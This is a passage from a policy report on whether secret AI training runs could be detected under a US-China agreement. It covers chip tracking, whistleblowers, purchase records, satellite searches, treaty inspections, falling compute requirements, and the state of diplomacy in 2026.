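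Tracking new chips also misses old ones. If sales kept doubling every nine months, chips made after tracking began would provide three-quarters of the world's computing within 18 months, but 32,000 older chips in a warehouse could still complete the 90-day run. Those chips would become more useful over time, because better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given ability. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that the reduction is about threefold a year. A verifier would have to find the older chips when the agreement began, or get a lead from another source.

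### Insiders, intercepts and money

An insider can tell a verifier what a building is for, which sensors often can't detect. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for controlling AI, of which five would protect whistleblowers and four would use interviews or other human sources. Baker and colleagues suggest six layers of verification, three of which rely on people. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by UN advisers, also lists whistleblower protection, so that employees can credibly confirm or contradict what their employers say. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes to work well, because they have strong precedents and can be used to test almost any kind of claim.

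The more people know about a secret site, the more likely it is that one of them will report it. If 200 people knew what a site was for, and each had an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 63%. With 40 people, it would be 18%. The 0.5% is only an illustration, and the true figure could be far lower, since Iraq's calutron project had some 27,000 employees and lasted nine years before a defector described it. A government can also make reports less likely by choosing loyal staff, telling most of them very little and punishing anyone who talks.

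AI researchers in the United States speak out publicly, but this is poor evidence that engineers on a military project would reveal a state secret. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the government to help develop ways of deliberately pacing AI development, which they could do legally. The number of people able to expose a secret project may also fall, because AI models are doing more of the research at these companies and could reduce the number of researchers such a project needs. It would still need technicians to replace failed parts.

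*Intercepted communications* could reveal a project even if nobody could read the data passing between its chips, because somebody has to order equipment, arrange power and report progress to officials. The Institute for Progress wants American intelligence agencies to focus on Chinese regulators, company executives, lead researchers and chip firms, and to let their China analysts see all the raw material. These recommendations don't show how much the agencies can already intercept. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that a careful state can suppress this kind of evidence.

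*Purchases and payments* are harder to avoid. Several smuggling cases imply a price of about $25,000 per H100, so 32,000 would cost about $800 million, or perhaps twice that on the black market, not including the building. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors said the front company had nowhere to store or use the huge number of servers it was buying. A seller that compared each order with the buyer's floor space and power supply might have become suspicious much sooner. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues for "know your customer" rules like those banks follow, partly because the US government otherwise can't know how China is using the chips.

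Governments probably know more about such purchases than the public does. US officials had put a hold on shipments to the Supermicro front company long before the case became public through the indictment. However, financial checks would be much less useful against a state that bought chips from its own factories and paid for them out of a secret budget.

*The movements of researchers* are the least tested source. Only two of the eight proposals include monitoring where AI researchers work. There is a good precedent, since Soviet scientists noticed in 1942 that American physicists had dropped out of view, but there seems to be no public case of this method exposing an AI project. AI researchers often change jobs, and companies keep much of their work unpublished, so a verifier would probably find many who had dropped out of view for innocent reasons.

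Any of these leads could be false, as Curveball's were, or come from a rival who wanted to cause trouble. They may be most useful for helping a verifier decide where to point its other sensors.

### What could a treaty add?

Without an agreement, a verifier that receives a tip can photograph the suspected building but can't enter it. A treaty could let inspectors in and require states to declare their chips in advance. Any chip found outside the declared sites would then be evidence of a violation, as an undeclared missile was under START I.

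Declarations would help most with the company that moves 32,000 of its 2 million chips to a secret site. Suppose inspectors chose chips at random from its list and asked to see them. Since 1.6% would be missing, a sample of 190 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them:

1 − 0.984<sup>190</sup> ≈ 0.95

Inspectors would need a way to identify each chip, or the company could show them the same ones twice. They would also need good records of chips that failed and were scrapped, or they would wrongly suspect honest companies. And checking a sample of declared chips can't reveal chips that the state never declared.

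To find computing capacity that sensors miss, six of the eight proposals include *challenge inspections*, which let one side demand access to a suspicious site. The host might refuse, as North Korea refused the IAEA in 1993, or remove the chips before the inspectors arrived. But it would struggle to remove the power supply and cooling plant as well, and satellites could detect the lorries leaving.

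Chips could also report their own location. In the version that Scher and Thiergart describe, servers around the world send a chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret digital key. A cheat could delay the reply, but no signal travels faster than light, so the response time limits how far away the chip can be. A chip that answers within 2 milliseconds must be within 300 km. Beijing is about 4,500 km from Singapore, so a chip in Beijing would need at least 30 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, and its owner could not claim that it was in the same city as the server.

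The weak point is the key, because anyone who extracted it could have a computer in Singapore respond in place of a chip in Beijing. A state could also disconnect the chip, and the verifier wouldn't know whether it had broken or moved. Existing chips would need an extra processor to support location checks. The Institute for Progress urged Congress in August to pass the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks to prevent smuggling.

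The most detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and check compliance by tracking chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the coalition would monitor clusters with as little computing power as 16 H100s. No satellite could find a site that small, so the draft relies on gathering chips into monitored buildings and halting production at any factory that inspectors can't track.

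Scher and Thiergart say most of the technical mechanisms they studied need years of development, and the Institute for Progress counts barely 50 people worldwide who work on technical verification of AI, by what it calls an optimistic measure. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, presents a fairly hopeful view that serious effort could make rules for large data centres verifiable within a few years. Physical inspections could begin sooner, because inspectors could count chips and install cameras with today's equipment if the governments allowed it.

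### Where governments stood in December 2026

By early December 2026 the United States and China had no agreement to limit training runs, so they had no such limits to verify. Their talks were about warning each other of accidents and keeping humans in control of weapons.

At an earlier meeting in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as a trap. The two countries still agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest in talks revived in spring 2026, after the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer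 systems alarmed both governments.

In September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The dialogue was to meet by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*), but VOA (2026) reported that it was not yet working by mid-November.

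When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent announced this afterwards, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it. The Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), referred more generally to keeping AI under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that both sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough.

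Chips remain the hardest subject. Before the September summit, the US trade representative said that export controls on chips were not part of the proposed AI talks, according to Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The United States and nine partners had also just promised to act together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. Under a treaty based on chip accounting, China would have to reveal where its chips are to the country trying to restrict its supply, and it may well refuse while that dispute lasts.

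Researchers from both countries are working on the problem together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how to turn general safety goals into specific claims that the other side can check. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They caution that the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both sides can accept will take more research, testing and contact with officials. The paper doesn't bind either government.

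The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States also prepare to look for secret computing capacity on its own. It argues that technical verification works only if each side is confident that the other has no large unreported data centres, and that governments might want a deal before the technology is ready. It therefore wants intelligence agencies to use human sources, intercepts, satellite images and chip accounting to find out where foreign competitors keep large amounts of computing and what they use it for. It compares this to how US agencies track nuclear material to support the IAEA. It also wants the Commerce Department to collect chipmakers' customer records in a registry. The registry would not need China's consent, but it would cover only chips that American companies sell.

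## How likely is it that a secret AI training run would be detected?

A verifier is more likely to find the chips for a secret training run than to detect the run itself. The run may be over in weeks, and a data centre looks the same from above whatever its chips are computing. Buying the chips and fitting out a building usually take longer and involve more people. Even so, a state might keep enough chips hidden for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and the number of chips it needs is falling fast as training methods improve.

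### How many chips could stay hidden?

One detailed attempt to answer this question is *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development and delay superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field, until 2040. The group recommends this plan but, according to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), gives it only a 3% to 15% chance of happening.

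In the scenario, companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare them first. Within a year, inspectors account for the holdings of every company with more than about 2,800. About 1% of chip sales still can't be traced to a location, mostly because smugglers kept no customer records or owners scrapped the chips. Satellite images then reveal half of these chips, and both governments offer money and amnesty to anyone who reports the rest.

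The group behind Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal on AI, estimates that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the Americans clear evidence of a violation. This assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that the United States carries out its side competently. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. In one branch of the scenario, a secret project has about 500,000, out of some 200 million worldwide. People often quote a higher figure, 1.5%, for the share of chips that would stay hidden. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, says that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips.

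The 98.5% is a share of chips, not the chance of catching a violator. At the speed assumed earlier, 500,000 H100s could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about six days. Even 0.1% of 200 million chips, or 200,000, could do it in two weeks. By the group's own figures, a state willing to cheat could probably acquire several times as many chips as such a run needs.

The estimate also depends on controls becoming much tighter than they are now. Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 was 660,000 H100-equivalents, about 3% of the world's stock. If smuggling kept pace with production, 6 million chips would be smuggled out of a stock of 200 million, four times the group's median. If smuggling had stopped in 2025, the 660,000 would be 0.3% of that larger stock. Many smuggled chips are probably in ordinary data centres whose owners would declare them under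 a deal, so the lower figure may be more accurate.

I am more doubtful about the satellites. They might well find half of the chips that went missing through bad records, because nobody would have disguised the buildings that hold them. The chips that matter are the ones a government hid on purpose, and those would be the hardest to find. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out disguised sites even as large as 100,000 H100-equivalents.

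The scenario team acknowledges that this part of its work is uncertain. Its members had different intuitions about secret projects while writing, and they have asked other researchers to improve the analysis.

### Would a small secret project get anywhere?

The group's main reassurance is that a secret project would progress slowly. About half of the 200 million chips would be used for AI research, so a secret project with 500,000 chips would have one for every 200 of those. Astral Codex Ten reports that even with 1.5% of the world's computing, a secret project would need more than a decade to reach an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an accelerating pace. In the scenario, the world's stock also grows to 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, when the hidden 500,000 would be less than a thousandth of 1% of the total.

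This argument assumes that progress comes mostly from chips. A secret project would benefit more from better algorithms, because ideas are much easier to copy than hardware. The plan makes almost all AI research public, so a secret project could use it too. For that reason, the plan tries to hold back new algorithms and let progress come from larger data centres.

Critics questioned this when the AI Futures Project opened the scenario to comments. One thought that researchers would probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, in which case watching large data centres would not be enough. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of computing power. A third doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, because they would be overworked and no president would want a diplomatic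 crisis over every new research paper. This critic would rather have governments dismantle chip factories, since physical objects are easier to control.

One author replied that hidden chips would be more valuable if there were fewer elsewhere. A secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little while everyone else had vastly more, but it could become dangerous if the rest of the world had stopped. The author did not think it was obvious which plan would work better. The critic guessed that spies would have a more than 70% chance of uncovering such a project in a world where the great powers had already destroyed their own chip industries. The critic also believed that most chips break after about five years. If so, a project that needs more than a decade would have to keep replacing them, which chip tracking is meant to prevent.

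### Research is harder to find than training

Before a large training run, developers test their ideas in many smaller experiments. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) examined how governments could check compliance with a ban on such research, and found that secret research would be harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes. Only the chips and data centres leave much of a physical trace, and research needs relatively few of them.

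Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of these innovations with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, which is a hundred-thousandth of the compute in the training run discussed here. Eight H100s draw 10 to 12 kW, while Iraq's calutron plant at Tarmiya had electrical transformers for 132 MW. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s.

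But a secret project eventually has to run larger experiments to use what it learns, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Larger experiments are easier to detect. Intelligence agencies might also detect a project through its researchers. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of researchers worldwide are relevant to the most advanced work, few enough for agencies to watch the most likely recruits.

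Scher gives whistleblowers the highest priority among methods for finding secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission rewards people who report financial crimes with 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But an engineer on a secret state project would be reporting their own government rather than a company, which is why Scher suggests offering asylum to the whistleblower's family.

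The AI Futures Project expects to be very confident by 2040 that no secret project exists, because of better lie detectors and ways to check computations without revealing their content. Lie detectors would need to improve a lot for this. Scher notes that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable screening tools, though even a weak signal could prompt a closer look.

### How falling computing needs change the answer

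As algorithms improve, training runs that reach a given capability become smaller and harder to find. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that rate holds, a run that needs 45 MW for 90 days today will need less than 10 MW for the same period in about ten months. The table also shows the threefold rate that Scher and Thiergart cited from an earlier estimate.

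| Yearly fall in computing needed | Below 10 MW after | Below 1 MW after | Below 0.1 MW after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold | 10 months | 2.1 years | 3.4 years |
| Threefold | 16 months | 3.5 years | 5.6 years |

A verifier might still find an undisguised 10 MW data centre by its cooling equipment. A 1 MW site would be harder to find, because the verifier would have to distinguish it from every other building with similar cooling, including ordinary data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that there are between 1,325 and 30,000 ordinary data centres of at least 1 MW.

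Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden sites to fail before other parts of a verification system. Inspectors who track new chips or monitor declared data centres already know that the chips exist, so smaller training runs make their work more expensive but not fundamentally different. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the start, they would need to search only for older ones, which is a good reason to start early.

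Developers have already trained strong models with much less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. DeepSeek-V3's developer reports that the model uses 37 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) to process each token (a short piece of text) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the run took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. At the speed assumed earlier, a run of this size would need only about 1,100 H100s and 1.5 MW for 90 days.

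A small cluster may still not be enough to compete with the leading developers, because the figure for a finished model leaves out failed attempts and earlier experiments. A project that copied published or stolen methods could skip many of these, so it would need less computing power than the company that invented the methods.

The sixfold rate may also be a poor guide to small secret runs. Scher cites research showing that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the size of the training run. An improvement that saves a lot in a huge run may save less in a small one, so the later columns of the table are less certain than the first.

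The rate would probably also fall if governments restricted research. Scher guesses that a ban would cut the effort going into advanced AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a cut to 10% would turn the ten months in the table into more than eight years. Scher calls the guess speculative, and AI systems might replace some of the missing researchers. The ban would protect a verifier's ability to find training runs, but the banned research is itself very hard to find.

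#### Does an old capability still matter?

A secret project that reproduces last year's best model doesn't overtake its rivals if they have improved in the meantime. The rivals benefit from the same algorithms and have far more chips. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, the United States and China would raise the permitted level of capability together, which should keep a small secret project behind.

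The reply is weaker if an agreement holds everyone at a fixed level, because a secret project could then pass the others, even if it took years. It is also weaker for abilities that are dangerous in themselves. A model that can break into computer systems could still do damage after better models exist, at least until defenders have used those models to repair the systems.

Astral Codex Ten accepts that falling costs would eventually defeat any agreement between countries that don't trust each other. Once a university's computers were powerful enough to train a dangerous model, anyone could hide a few such computers. According to the post, this would probably take decades, partly because the plan would slow the improvements that lower costs. At the rates in the table, the hardware for a 45 MW run would fit in a shipping container in three and a half to six years.

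### Training at several sites

Splitting a training run among several data centres normally requires very fast connections, because all the chips exchange results after each step. Newer methods let separate groups of chips work independently for longer before combining their results.

Public research has made it much more practical to train one model across separate sites. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, described work by Google DeepMind that cut the data capacity needed between sites about a hundredfold. Prime Intellect, an AI start-up, had also trained a 10-billion-parameter model across separate sites. That model is small by leading standards, so it doesn't prove that a state could train a leading model over ordinary links. Google's early Gemini model is better evidence that the general approach works at large scale, though it relied on the company's own fast network.

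If a developer split a 45 MW run among nine 5 MW sites, each site would be below the 10 MW limit for satellite searches, but the verifier would have nine chances to find one. If it had an independent 10% chance of finding each site, it would have a 61% chance of finding at least one. With a 23% chance for each, that would rise to about 90%, the same as in a search with a 90% chance of finding one large building.

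After finding the first site, the verifier's main difficulty would be connecting it to the others. A 5 MW data centre is common enough to have an innocent explanation, and it couldn't complete the run in 90 days on its own. The verifier might find the connection through the company that bought the chips or the people who maintained them. Searches for single large buildings therefore become much less useful, and purchase records and human sources somewhat more so. Scher suggests that an agreement might also ban research on decentralised training, because advances in it would endanger verification.

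### Why governments might refuse the access that detection needs

The higher estimates of what a verifier could find assume that governments open their records and data centres to each other. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) doubts that this would be straightforward. Daley considers an agreement that requires the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a certain size. Chip inventories and records of each cluster's use would help verifiers check the declarations.

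Daley thinks such monitoring is promising, since data centres and their power supplies are visible. But he argues that improving one part of verification can make another worse. Detailed records of chip use would help reveal a violation, but they could also expose a developer's methods or a weakness that the other side might exploit in a crisis. If governments withheld details to protect these secrets, more uncertainty would remain, and domestic opponents of the agreement could use it to demand more intrusive inspections. Better AI tools for analysing the records would not solve the problem, because they would uncover more secrets as well as more violations.

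The AI Futures Project's plan would show each country where nearly all of the other's chips were, which would be useful in a war. The plan tries to turn this vulnerability into an advantage by putting American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where each side could destroy its own equipment or the other's if the deal collapsed. A critical review, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that leaders would hesitate to put so much of their economy within a rival's reach, especially when the plan includes so little about how to settle disputes before either side resorts to destroying data centres. I find the objection persuasive. It also affects the 98.5% figure, which depends on records that a government would not provide if it refused the deal.

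Daley does not estimate the chance of detection. He recalls that the numbers in the 1963 dispute over nuclear test inspections, seven and three a year, came from political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not from seismologists. Washington and Beijing would have to make the same kind of judgement about hidden chips, and whichever was ahead might accept less uncertainty because it had more to lose.

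### Would detection come in time?

A verifier has to find a secret training site early enough for other governments to stop the run. A state can dismantle a banned missile after inspectors find it, but a trained model is a file that its owner can copy. Finding the data centre after the run has ended would not undo the training, although the owner would still need many chips to use the model widely.

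Suppose a secret training run lasts 90 days, and the verifier has a 50% chance of finding the site in each year after work on it begins, spread evenly over time. Once the site is found, governments need six months to stop the project.

| Type of site | Found before the run starts | Found before the run ends | Found at least six months before the run ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| New site, built in two years | 75% | 79% | 70% |
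| Existing building, fitted out in four months | 21% | 33% | 6% |

The 50% rate is an assumption, and a real verifier would probably do better during construction and worse afterwards. But the comparison holds for other rates too. At a new site, most of the chance of detection comes before the run starts. In an existing building, the verifier has so little time that it would probably find the site too late or not at all. If the state already had 500,000 hidden chips, the verifier would have only about a 1% chance of finding the site during a six-day run.

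The response may take longer than six months. The Soviet government took six years to admit that the Krasnoyarsk radar broke the ABM Treaty. Daley suggests that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what should follow. They would then at least not have to argue about the rules while the training run continued.

The review of *AI 2040* argues that governments have no equivalent of radar for telling when an AI project has become dangerous. Radar can detect a missile launch, and both nuclear powers know that the other would see one. With AI, governments would depend on experts, who might disagree about what they were seeing.

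This is a serious problem for a rule based on how dangerous a model is, but less so for a rule that every large cluster must be declared. Under a declaration rule, an undeclared cluster is a violation whatever its chips are doing, so governments could act before the training run began, without first agreeing on what the model might become.
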